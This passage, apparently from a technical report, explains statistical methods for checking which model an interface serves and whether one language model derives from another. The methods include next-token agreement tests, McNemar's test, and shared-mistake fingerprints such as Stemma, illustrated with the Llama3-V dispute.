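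A system can also fail a test without any change to its weights. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a provider places before the user's question, on five small open-weight models. They tried three prompts on each model, which were a single space, a short sentence and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Across the 15 comparisons, Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model ten times and the rank-based test eight times. With just the single space, Model Equality Testing rejected three of the five models.

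The paper's own method, AgentProv, looks at which tool a model picks when several would do, such as three calendar programs with different names. It made one error in the 15 comparisons and rejected equality for all 630 pairs among 36 different models. Those pairs included the fine-tuned Hermes models and the models they were built on, but each Hermes model was closer to its own base than to the other Hermes models. The distance between two models can therefore suggest ancestry even when the test rejects equality.

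The size of the distance doesn't reliably show whether an interface serves a different model either. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights (an MMD of 0.03) as Llama-3 8B was from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference copy's, which could result from different sampling settings.

An investigator can sometimes detect a hidden prompt by counting tokens, because many interfaces report how many input tokens they processed. If the investigator's message has 40 tokens under the model's official format and the interface reports 65, the provider has probably added something. Wang and colleagues found extra tokens at five of nine commercial interfaces. Model Equality Testing rejected all five, while AgentProv rejected only the one with the longest addition, 25 tokens. Nobody outside those companies knows which model each was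 running, so the comparison can't show which test was right.

### Running the check in a compliance case

Each method requires something different from the developer.

| Test | Queries to the interface in the main experiments | What the investigator needs from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | About 250 completions | Sampled text |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 completions | Sampled text and token probabilities |
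| KBF | 105 to 681 short factual questions | Answers from a trusted interface |
| AgentProv | 1,000 tool choices | Tool choices from a trusted copy or interface |

An official investigating a developer can't use the developer's interface as the reference, as someone checking a reseller could, because that interface is in doubt. The official needs the declared checkpoint, perhaps loaded on the developer's computers under supervision, and has to match it to the training records. Without that check, the developer could supply the wrong checkpoint and serve the same one to the public, and the equality test would pass. An official who has no checkpoint can still test the interface's current answers against its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest. That would reveal a change during the investigation but not which model the interface served at the start.

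If the interface fails the check, the official should ask for its numerical precision, system prompt and sampling settings, apply them to the reference copy and test again. A match would explain the first failure, and the lineage test could go ahead on the reference copy. If the difference remains, the official can attribute any lineage result from the interface only to the system that answered, not to the declared checkpoint.

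How much a pass shows depends on which requests were sampled. Fang and colleagues simulated providers that diverted a random share of requests. That share had to reach 15 to 55 percent, depending on the models, before a version of KBF with two rounds of questions had a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion. Random diversion of a few percent would probably do little harm to a lineage test, but selective diversion could ruin one. Under the rule that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, questions typed into an ordinary chat window would all reach DeepSeek's model, while lineage probes sent through a coding tool might reach Claude. The official should therefore mix the two sets of questions and send them through the same accounts and software over the same period.

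## Comparing next-token choices with those of unrelated models

Once an investigator knows which model is answering, a simple test of lineage is to measure how often the suspect continues a sentence with the same token as the source. Nikolić and colleagues developed this idea into Model Provenance Testing, which compares the suspect's agreement with the source to its agreement with control models. The procedure needs only text from each model, so an official could run it before obtaining any records from the developer.

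### The procedure

The investigator first needs many unfinished sentences whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be". Nikolić and colleagues had five popular language models write prompts of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) paid only $22.14 for more than 114,000 such prompts.

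The test then runs as follows:

1. Draw $T$ prompts at random from the stock.
2. Send each prompt to the suspect $g$, the source $f$ and the control models $c_1,\dots,c_m$, and record the first token of each reply.
3. Calculate how often the source's token matches the suspect's, and how often each control's token does.
4. For each control, run a z-test of whether the source's rate is higher than the control's.
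5. Apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which tightens the thresholds to allow for running several tests.
6. Declare that the suspect derives from the source only if every one of the tests rejects its null hypothesis.

The two agreement rates in step 3 are

$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_j)=g(x_j)\},\qquad \mu_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{c_i(x_j)=g(x_j)\},$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$th prompt. Both rates involve the suspect. The procedure never compares the source with the controls directly.

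The usual z-test for two proportions divides the gap between the rates by the amount of random variation to expect in that gap:

$$z_i=\frac{\mu-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar p_i(1-\bar p_i)/T}},\qquad \bar p_i=\frac{\mu+\mu_i}{2}.$$

A larger $z_i$ gives a smaller p-value. To apply the correction, the investigator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$th with $\alpha/(m-k+1)$, where $\alpha$ is normally 0.05. With three controls, the thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05.

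The correction is stricter than necessary here. A false declaration would require the investigator to reject every null hypothesis, including at least one true one, and testing each control at the 0.05 threshold already keeps the chance of that below 5 percent. The correction does little harm, however, because the closest control usually has the largest p-value, so it is tested at the full 0.05 threshold anyway.

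All the models have to receive the prompts in the same format. Zhang and colleagues scored pairs of models by their agreement rate alone and got an AUC of 0.988 with identical raw prompts, but only 0.556 when some of the models received the prompts inside chat formatting.

### A worked example

Suppose an investigator sends 1,000 prompts. The source matches the suspect on 62 percent of them, and three controls match it on 56, 50 and 40 percent. For the closest control, $\bar p$ is 0.59, so

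$$z=\frac{0.62-0.56}{\sqrt{2\times0.59\times0.41/1000}}\approx2.7,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.003. The second control gives a $z$ of about 5.4 and the third about 9.8, with p-values far below their thresholds. The investigator rejects all three null hypotheses and declares that the suspect derives from the source.

If the rates stay the same with 3,000 prompts, $z$ for the closest control rises to about 4.7 and the p-value falls to about one in a million. The gap is still six percentage points, but the investigator has measured it more precisely.

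A control that matches the suspect more often can change the verdict. If the best control matched the suspect on 59 percent of prompts, $z$ would be 1.4 with 1,000 prompts and the p-value about 0.085, so the investigator could not declare derivation. With 3,000 prompts, the same three-point gap would give a $z$ of 2.4 and a p-value of about 0.009, which would be enough to declare it.

### When the parent is unknown

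Nikolić and colleagues' second version of the test is for an investigator who has a list of possible sources but no reason to suspect one in particular. It pools the candidate sources with the controls and finds the model that agrees with the suspect most often. If that model is a control, the investigator names no parent. If it is a candidate, the investigator tests its agreement rate against that of every other model in the pool and names it as the parent only if it passes every comparison. With $s$ candidates and $m$ controls, that takes $s+m-1$ comparisons. If the investigator instead ran the first version separately on each candidate, the chance of a false match would rise with the number of candidates.

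The test can fail to identify a model's parent when two candidates are closely related. Suppose an official is tracing the origin of model C, and the candidates are the models from jobs A and B. If job B changed A's model only slightly, both may match C on about 80 percent of prompts, while every control matches it on about 40. Neither candidate beats the other by a significant margin, so the test identifies no parent, even though C almost certainly belongs to the same family. The official should check whether the top candidate failed to beat a control or only another candidate before treating a negative result as evidence of independence.

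### What a small p-value rejects

The null hypothesis for each control is $\mu\le\mu_i$, meaning that the suspect agrees with the source no more often than with that control. Rejecting it establishes a difference in agreement, which is much weaker than showing that the suspect derives from the source.

Only the draw of prompts is random in this calculation. In the worked example, a p-value of 0.003 means that if the suspect agreed equally often with the source and the closest control over all such prompts, about 0.3% of random samples of 1,000 prompts would show a gap of six points or more. The p-value doesn't measure how often two unrelated models have a real gap of that size.

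Such gaps appear in one of Nikolić and colleagues' benchmarks. Its pretrained models agreed with each other on 33 percent of random prompts on average, but GPT-2 large and GPT-2 medium, which the benchmark counts as separately pretrained, agreed on 64 percent. If an investigator took one as the source and the other as the suspect, and used only controls with average agreement, 1,000 prompts would give a $z$ of about 14. The p-value would be extremely small, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the suspect derives from the source. Two Pythia models trained on different versions of the same data agreed on 62 percent, the same rate as the source in the worked example.

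The training-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues rejects independence. Its p-value comes from the random shuffle of the training data, so the investigator doesn't need to measure how similar unrelated models can be.

An investigator who infers descent from a difference in next-token agreement relies on two assumptions, which Nikolić and colleagues state explicitly. The assumptions are that derived models resemble their parents more than they resemble other models, and that the controls show how much agreement to expect without descent. Sending more prompts reduces the sampling error but does not make either assumption true.

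### Using the same prompts for both rates

The z-test formula above assumes that the two agreement rates come from separate sets of prompts. But the source and the control answer the same prompts, and the investigator compares both with the same answers from the suspect. The suspect's answers are easier to match on some prompts than on others, so the source and the control will often both match or both fail to match.

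McNemar's test is designed for paired results like these. It ignores the prompts on which both models match the suspect or neither does. If only the source matches on $b$ prompts and only the control matches on $c$, then

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

The gap between the two rates is $(b-c)/T$, so it is the same as before. The strength of the evidence now depends on how much the two sets of matches overlap. The table shows three possible overlaps when the source has 620 matches and the control has 560.

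| Both match the suspect | Only the source matches | Only the control matches | McNemar $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 | 273 | 213 | 2.7 |
| 400 | 220 | 160 | 3.1 |
| 480 | 140 | 80 | 4.0 |

The first row is roughly what we would expect if the source's and the control's matches were unrelated, and there the paired test gives the same answer as the ordinary z-test. When the matches overlap more, the paired test gives stronger evidence from the same 1,000 prompts.

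Researchers already use McNemar's test to compare language models' answers to the same questions under two conditions. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), for example, Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct responded faithfully to only the first version of 89 items and only the second version of 21, out of 940, a highly significant difference of 7.2 percentage points. Even a large difference is weak evidence if it rests on few disagreements. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed items under one prompt and 18 of 20 under another. Only five answers had changed, four in one direction and one in the other, so the p-value was 0.38 even before the Holm correction.

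A paired test would let an investigator use fewer prompts, but its null hypothesis is still equal agreement. It would flag GPT-2 large and GPT-2 medium with even stronger statistical significance.

### How well it worked

Nikolić and colleagues tested their method on two collections of models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The collections included more than 600 models in total, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters each.

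The first benchmark, Bench-A, starts from ten widely used pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers deliberately included pairs of similar models from Meta, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba. For each of the ten, they randomly picked ten fine-tuned versions whose uploaders had named the parent.

Bench-B is larger and messier. The researchers downloaded the 1,000 most popular models with fewer than a billion parameters and removed non-English and poor-quality ones. They identified 57 pretrained models, 383 derived ones and 148 with no known relative in the set. When the uploader had not named a parent, the researchers inferred it from the model's name, its description or the similarity of its weights. Some of the test's apparent mistakes could therefore be labeling errors.

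For the main experiments, they used the version for an unknown parent and put all of a benchmark's pretrained models in the pool. They reported *precision*, the share of positive results that are correct, and *recall*, the true positive rate. Precision also depends on how many of the tested models are derived, and every model tested in Bench-A was derived.

| Prompts | Bench-A precision | Bench-A recall | Bench-B precision | Bench-B recall |
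|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Nikolić and colleagues report precision of 90 to 95 percent and recall of 80 to 90 percent across the two benchmarks when testing with 3,000 prompts. Precision and recall varied by only 1 to 4 percentage points across five separate sets of 1,000 prompts.

#### Why more prompts lowered precision

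Precision fell as the number of prompts rose, although a larger sample normally makes a statistical test more reliable. With few prompts, only large gaps are significant, and those mostly come from descent. With more prompts, small gaps also become significant, and these can arise because two models learned from similar data or because one control is unusually weak.

Under the formula, the lead the source needs over the closest control shrinks as the number of prompts grows. When agreement is around 60 percent, the source needs a lead of about 5.1 percentage points to pass with 500 prompts, but only 2.1 points with 3,000. With the 100,000 prompts that Qiu and colleagues used, the ordinary z-test would accept a lead of less than half a point. Unrelated models probably differ by that much sometimes.

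An investigator could require a minimum gap as well as a small p-value, for example by testing whether the source beats every control by at least five points. They would have to choose that minimum using models with known histories, since the z-test doesn't determine it.

More prompts also can't correct a wrong ranking. The true parent agreed with the derived model more often than any other pretrained model did in 93 percent of cases in Bench-A and 89 percent in Bench-B. In the remaining cases, another pretrained model agreed more often, and a larger sample would tend to make the investigator more confident in the wrong parent. Recall had already reached 89 and 82 percent with 3,000 prompts, so more prompts could add little.

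#### When the investigator names a parent

Precision was close to 100 percent when Nikolić and colleagues named one suspected parent in advance. They combined the 100 true pairs in Bench-A with 100 false ones, made by matching each derived model with a randomly chosen pretrained model that was not its parent. They built 766 pairs from Bench-B in a similar way.

That result probably overstates how safe an accusation would be. A false positive occurred only when the method picked a wrong parent and the researchers had happened to name the same one. If the method picks a wrong parent 5 percent of the time and there are nine wrong parents, a wrong parent named at random will match the method's choice only about 0.6 percent of the time. But real investigators are likely to name a model because it resembles the suspect model, and the method tends to confuse such models with the true parent.

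In Bench-A, the pool also always contained the true parent, which would usually score higher than a wrongly named one. If a developer hiding a model's origin never released the true parent, the investigator would have to rely on the other controls to show that the named parent is wrong.

Qiu and colleagues reran the test on Bench-A with named parents and ten controls, and measured 97 percent precision and 89 percent recall. They compared it with their own method, which also uses next-token matches but pairs the results prompt by prompt. For each prompt, every model in the pool scores 0 if it matches the suspect and 1 if it doesn't. The investigator finds the model with the lowest average score, then repeatedly shuffles the scores among the models within each prompt to see how low the lowest average would fall by chance. If the actual lowest average is below nearly all the shuffled ones, the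 investigator records that model as a possible ancestor, removes it from the pool and repeats the process with the rest.

This method reached 99 percent precision and 92 percent recall on the same pairs. Replacing exact token matches with a measure of similar meaning raised recall to 96 percent. These improvements are modest, and the null hypothesis is still about agreement, namely that all the models left in the pool are equally close to the suspect.

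### Choosing the controls

Nikolić and colleagues also ran the test with fewer controls. They drew random subsets of the pretrained models, ran each benchmark 100 times for every subset size and sent 3,000 prompts per test. With only four controls, precision was 55 percent on Bench-A and below 10 percent on Bench-B.

The difference comes from the greater variety of models in Bench-B. Bench-A contains capable general-purpose models, so almost any four of them give a rough idea of how often such models agree. Bench-B includes medical models, coding models and some very small ones. If a suspect writes code and all four controls are general chat models, an unrelated coding model can easily agree with the suspect more often than the controls do. If three of the 57 pretrained models in Bench-B specialised in code, a random choice of four controls would miss all three about 80 percent of the time.

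An investigator can improve on randomly drawn controls by choosing models that match the source's language, purpose and ability. For a French model that writes Python, Nikolić and colleagues suggest other French models and other Python models, or ideally models that do both. For the general-purpose Llama-3.2-1B, their examples are Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2 large and Qwen2-1.5B. If the investigator doesn't know what the source specialises in, a larger and more varied set of controls is safer.

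Similar training data may matter more than a similar design. *TokenPrint* (2026) measures how much more alike two models' outputs are than a baseline would predict. Models in the Pythia family, all trained on the public dataset the Pile, score 0.43 with one another. RWKV-4-Pile, which has a different architecture and tokeniser but the same training data, also scores 0.43 with them. Cerebras-GPT, from another organisation, scores 0.35. For a suspected descendant of a Pythia model, RWKV-4-Pile would therefore be a tougher and more informative control than a model with a similar architecture but different training data.

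It also helps to choose controls that share the tested models' vocabulary. One model may produce "fragile" as a single token while another splits it into two, so their first tokens would differ even when both were about to write the same word. A derived model usually keeps its parent's vocabulary, and this alone could make it look closer to its parent than to controls that split words differently.

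Controls can also be too similar to the suspect. If a control derives from the source, it will agree with the suspect almost as often as the source does, hiding a genuine link between the two. A control that derives from the suspect would have the same effect. Adding controls does little statistical harm, because the closest one is still tested at the 0.05 threshold, but each added control might be an undisclosed relative of the source or the suspect.

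Some strong models may agree with almost any other model more often than weak models do, so the test could favour a strong source whatever the suspect. An easy way to check for this is to run the same source and controls against several models known not to derive from the source. If the source also agrees with those models more often than the controls do, a similar result for the suspect is very weak evidence of derivation.

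#### Controls for one developer's models

When a developer admits that training jobs B and C both started from A, the official needs controls that were also trained from A but without job B. The official can also use A itself as a control.

Agreement with A is the most informative comparison. Qiu and colleagues found that models resemble their parents most and their more distant ancestors progressively less. If C went through job B, it should agree with B more often than with A. Suppose C matches B on 84 percent of 3,000 prompts and A on 80 percent. The z-test gives about 4.0, so the official can reject, with some confidence, the hypothesis that C agrees equally often with both.

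Similar training could also produce this result, so the ideal control would be another sibling trained on the same instruction data as C but without job B.

Neither study shows how often this comparison would succeed. Nikolić and colleagues considered only pretrained models as possible parents, so they never had to distinguish a parent from a grandparent. Qiu and colleagues included 118 chains with a grandparent, a parent and a child, but scored their method on finding both ancestors, not on putting them in order.

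In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee chose difficult negative examples from the same model family. Their test requires the service to report a probability for each token it returns. Across 182 model variants in six families, it detected descendants with an AUC of 0.85 to 1.00, depending on the setting. It could not recover the family tree or identify which derivative a service was running, and they conclude that such evidence can support screening but not definitive attribution.

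### Getting by with fewer queries

Three thousand one-token answers cost very little from most services, but some services are expensive or limit the number of requests. A long run of strange sentence fragments could also attract attention. Nikolić and colleagues reduced the number of queries to the suspect by choosing prompts on which the source and control models already disagree.

Disagreement among known models is measured by *entropy*, which is higher when their answers are spread more evenly over more tokens. If nine of ten models give the same next token for a prompt and one gives another, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If the ten split evenly among five tokens on a second prompt, it is about 2.3 bits. A match on the second prompt is stronger evidence of derivation, because fewer unrelated models would produce it by chance.

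To choose each prompt, the investigator draws $k$ candidates at random, runs them through all the known models and keeps the candidate with the highest score. The score gives more weight to separating pairs of models that have agreed most often on the prompts chosen so far. This stops the selection from concentrating on models that are easy to tell apart.

With $k=64$, agreement between GPT-2 large and GPT-2 medium fell from 64 percent to 16 percent, and the average for all pairs in Bench-B fell from 33 percent to 6 percent. About 250 selected prompts gave the same recall as 1,000 random ones, and 500 selected prompts kept precision and recall in the ranges that had previously required 3,000. Selecting prompts thus reduced the number of queries to the suspect model by a factor of four to six.

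Selecting prompts this way shifts work to the known models. Selecting 500 prompts with $k=64$ means sending 32,000 candidates to every source and control. This is reasonable if the investigator can run those models privately, but less attractive if the source is only available through a paid service. The same prompts can be reused for many suspects.

The p-value also loses its formal guarantee. The z-test assumes independent random prompts, but the extra credit for similar pairs makes each selected prompt depend on the earlier ones. A p-value of 0.003 may therefore not correspond to a 0.3 percent error rate, even for the limited hypothesis of equal agreement.

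A fixed score would avoid this dependence. If the investigator always kept the candidate with the highest entropy from a fresh set of $k$, without looking at earlier choices, the selected prompts would again be independent. The p-value would then apply to agreement on prompts chosen this way. Nikolić and colleagues did not test this simpler rule, and it might save fewer queries.

They also tried to save queries to the known models by dropping sources and controls from the comparison once these had fallen clearly behind. On Bench-A, this cut the average number of queries per model from 1,000 to 605, but recall fell from 86 to 63 percent. On Bench-B, it saved only about a fifth of the queries, and recall fell from 68 to 42 percent.

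## Choosing questions that only related models answer alike

Nikolić and colleagues reduced the number of queries they needed by choosing prompts on which known models disagree. An investigator can go further by choosing questions to which the source gives an unusual wrong answer. If the suspect makes the same mistake, luck and general competence are both poor explanations for the match.

### Why a shared rare mistake counts for more

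The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a match favours a link between two models:

$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{related})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{unrelated})}$$

Suppose the source model answers an easy question correctly, and a derived model has a 95 percent chance of giving the same answer, compared with 85 percent for an unrelated model. A match then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Now suppose the source gives a wrong answer to a harder question, and 80 percent of derived models but only 5 percent of unrelated models give the same wrong answer. A match on that question has a likelihood ratio of 16. The investigator would need about 25 independent matches on easy questions to get as much evidence as from that one shared mistake.

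The mistake has to be both rare and likely to survive further training. If further training corrected it in nine out of ten derived models, a match would be only twice as probable for related models as for unrelated ones. When a mistake usually survives, its absence is evidence that the models are unrelated. In the second example, a mismatch is nearly five times as probable if they are unrelated. None of these ratios is the probability that two models are related, and neither is a p-value.

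Scholars who trace the history of hand-copied texts reason in the same way. Two manuscripts of one work agree on most words because both contain that work. If both leave out the same line or contain the same odd substitution, one scribe probably copied from the other manuscript, or both copied from a lost one. A slip that many scribes would make independently is much weaker evidence of copying. Scholars call the resulting family tree a *stemma*, and Zhang and colleagues named their provenance test after it.

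As with manuscripts, a shared mistake is better evidence of a common origin than of who copied whom. If models B and C both started from A and repeat a mistake that A already made, the match doesn't help determine whether C derives from B. A mistake that first appeared during B's training would be far more useful.

### The Llama3-V dispute

Mistakes of this kind were central to a dispute in 2024. On May 29, a team that included two Stanford undergraduates announced Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Other developers soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Chinese company ModelBest had built with researchers at Tsinghua University. Both models started from Meta's Llama 3, so some resemblance was to be expected.

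The Chinese team had also trained its model to read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, texts written on strips of bamboo between 475 and 221 BC. According to ECNS (2024), a Chinese news site, the team had spent several months scanning and annotating the characters and had never released the data. Llama3-V could read the slips too. Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* quotes Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor on the MiniCPM team, as saying that "even the error examples are the same".

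The shared ability is strong evidence because Llama3-V's developers could not have obtained the same training data from a public source. The shared errors are stronger evidence, since two models that had learned to read the slips separately would probably misread different characters. Neither the ability nor the errors could easily have come from Llama 3, so the evidence concerns the later training job, as it must in a dispute over whether C went through job B. It doesn't entirely rule out that Llama3-V was trained on MiniCPM's answers, which could pass on some of the same errors.

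Java Tech Enthusiast's post *Did Stanford's Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?* reports that the two models gave identical answers on 87 percent of 1,000 images of bamboo slips. Llama3-V made 236 errors and MiniCPM made 194, and both were wrong on 182 images. If each image has one correct answer, both models were right on 752 images, so about 118 of the 870 identical answers must have been identical mistakes. The post summarizes other material and doesn't say who ran the test, so these numbers are worth following up but not established.

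The two undergraduates, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, apologised on June 3 and said they had taken the model down. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reports that on June 2 they admitted its architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reports that they admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers. These statements support the accusation but don't settle whether anyone copied weights, since a developer can copy an architecture and train new weights for it.

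A test built on unpublished data is persuasive, but outsiders can't easily check the result. Here, the accusers held the images and the correct answers. In a compliance case, an official would have to get examples of job B's private data from the developer under investigation.

### How often unrelated models make the same mistake

Few cases come with private data, so an investigator usually has to use public questions, and unrelated models share many mistakes on those. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm.

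| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

These averages include some related pairs, but those pairs don't explain the result. On the Hugging Face data, a regression estimates the figure at about 40 percent for models from different companies with different architectures and average accuracy. Suppose a derived model shares 90 percent of its parent's mistakes. An investigator who assumed that unrelated models choose wrong answers at random would calculate a likelihood ratio of about 7 for each shared mistake. With the measured rate of about 40 percent, the ratio is only a little above 2.

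More accurate models also share more mistakes. On Helm, having the same developer raises the predicted agreement between two models by only about 2 percentage points, while both being one standard deviation more accurate than average raises it by more than 13 points. Two accurate models from rival companies may therefore look more alike than two less accurate models from the same company.

The most extreme pair on Helm was Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those, all but about four. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two. A benchmark that labelled them unrelated might count a correct detection as a false positive.

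Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for the agreement that accurate models reach simply by being right, using a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Here the observed agreement, $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$, is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. If only the chosen answers are available, each chosen option gets a probability of 1. The expected agreement, $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$, is what two independent models with the same accuracies as these two would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

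Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64 percent of questions and both be wrong on 4 percent. They would choose the same wrong option on a third of that 4 percent, so the agreement expected by chance, $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$, is about 0.653. If they actually agree on 75 percent of the questions, CAPA is $(0.75-0.653)/(1-0.653)$, or about 0.28. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

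Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band, to exclude the effects of shared weights and distillation. Average similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and changing the architecture did not seem enough to avoid it.

A positive CAPA score is not evidence of descent, because the formula treats all wrong options as equally attractive, and real questions often contain one tempting wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models failed the same 160 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. If the models had chosen wrong options at random, about 23 percent of them would have picked the most popular one on a given question. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. *Do Large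 Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

The number of plausible mistakes also matters. If the bamboo-slip figures are right, the two models gave the same wrong answer on about 65 percent of the images that both misread, close to the Helm average of 60 percent. But a Helm question has only three wrong options, whereas a model can misread an ancient character in many ways. An investigator has to find out how common each mistake is among unrelated models.

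### Choosing the questions with Stemma

Stemma, the test by Zhang and colleagues, selects mistakes that the source makes consistently and an unrelated model does not share. Finding them requires the source's raw scores for the answer options. The test compares only the chosen options, so the suspect's wording doesn't have to match the source's.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. **Choose a prompt format for each model.** Try six layouts on 100 practice questions. Discard any layout that leads the model to choose the same letter more than 70 percent of the time, then keep the one that most often gets a readable answer.
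2. **Question the source.** Draw 3,000 four-option questions from MMLU, a public test of academic and professional knowledge. Present each one in four orders, so that every option appears once as A, B, C and D. The source's decision is the option it chooses most often.
3. **Drop correct answers.** Keep only the questions on which the source's decision is wrong.
4. **Check stability.** Keep a question only if the source chose the same wrong option in at least three of the four orders. This removes decisions that depend on a preference for a letter or position.
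5. **Check robustness.** In each order, subtract the log-probability of the best competing option from that of the chosen option. Drop the question if the average margin is negative. A large margin suggests that light training won't change the answer.
6. **Check specificity.** Put the question to an unrelated *background model*, by default Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Drop it if that model chooses the same wrong option in two or more of the four orders.
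7. **Rank the remaining questions** and keep the best 40.

The ranking rewards a large average margin $r$ and penalises the share $b$ of background answers that match the source's mistake:

$$\text{score}=\mathrm{clip}\big(z(r),-2,2\big)-0.5\,z(b)$$

The function $z$ gives the number of standard deviations a value lies above or below the average for the remaining questions. Clipping $z(r)$ to between −2 and 2 stops a few very large margins from dominating the ranking.

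Suppose a question asks which metal has some property, and the source wrongly chooses copper in three of the four orders. Copper's margins over the best alternative are 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and −0.4, which average 1.0. The background model chooses copper in one order. The question passes every filter, and its rank determines whether it is among the final 40.

The investigator then puts the 40 questions to the suspect in all four orders and calculates the alignment score:

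$$A=\frac{\text{answers that match the source's stored decisions}}{40\times4}$$

Unreadable replies count as mismatches. A suspect that repeats the stored mistake in 120 of the 160 answers scores 0.75.

#### What selection adds

Of the 40 random questions described earlier, Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its instruction-tuned descendant on 32 and the same answer as the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B on 21. Of 40 questions that Stemma selected, it matched the descendant on 39 and the unrelated model on 10, the number expected from blind guessing. If these rates were typical, the likelihood ratio for one match would rise from about 1.5 to 3.9.

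Multiplying the ratios for the 40 questions gives a meaningless figure, because it assumes that every unrelated model has the same 25 percent chance of matching on each question, independently of the others. With 39 matches and one mismatch, the result would be more than $10^{21}$ in favour of a link.

Unrelated models differ in how much they resemble the source. Suppose 90 percent of them match it on about 25 percent of the selected questions, while the other 10 percent, which were trained on similar data, match it on 70 percent. The average match rate is 29.5 percent. An investigator who treated the questions as 40 independent trials at that rate would calculate that an unrelated model has less than a one in a million chance of 28 or more matches. But about 6 percent of unrelated models would score that high, because more than half of those trained on similar data would.

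The selection process can make this worse. One background model may happen to avoid a mistake that is common among other models, and several of the 40 questions may depend on the same misconception. Asking each question in four orders reduces noise in the answers but adds little new evidence. The investigator should therefore treat the alignment score as a single result for the suspect and compare it with the scores of many unrelated models.

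#### Results on known models

Zhang and colleagues tested this method, Stemma, on 56 public models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They built fingerprints for 14 source models and compared each source with the other 55 models, giving 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. The AUC was 0.967. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, Stemma detected 86 of the related pairs (87.8 percent).

The strict threshold depends on only a few mistakes, since 1 percent of the 672 unrelated pairs is between six and seven. The pairs also aren't independent. The models belong to seven groups, so there are only 42 ways to pair a source's group with an unrelated suspect's group, and each accounts for 16 pairs. Three groups come from the Qwen family, which makes the benchmark harder, but the results can't show how Stemma would perform with a source from a completely different developer.

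Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each part of the selection contributed, using 40 questions every time.

| Choice of the 40 questions | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the whole pool | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| Random, from the source's wrong answers | 0.844 | 43.9% |
| Random, from questions that passed every filter | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| Highest-ranked questions | 0.967 | 87.8% |

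Dropping the correct answers tripled the true positive rate, which is the best direct evidence here that shared mistakes are a stronger sign that two models are related than shared knowledge is. The other filters and the ranking then doubled the rate.

Changing the background model made little difference. The AUC was between 0.959 and 0.967 when each of three background models was used alone, and 0.973 when all three were pooled. The source of the questions mattered more. The true positive rate was 85.7 percent with MMLU-Pro but only 71.4 and 58.2 percent with two tests of common sense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowledge questions work better because their answers have clearer boundaries. Using more than 40 questions helped little.

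The method may need harder questions for stronger models. If the source answers 95 percent of 3,000 questions correctly, only the 150 it gets wrong remain as candidates before the other filters apply. Many of those may be ambiguous or have a wrong official answer, and other strong models may give the same answers that are marked wrong. A small background model would not necessarily reveal this overlap, so background models, like controls, should be about as capable as the source.

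Stemma needs little compute once the models are available. On one graphics processor, building a fingerprint took about four and a half minutes and testing a suspect model took 38 seconds. Its large lead over other methods in the main benchmark depends partly on prompt formatting, because many of the comparisons mixed raw and chat prompts.

#### Adapting Stemma to separate training jobs

If an official used Phi-3.5 as the background model and B as the source, many of the selected mistakes would probably be ones that B inherited from A.

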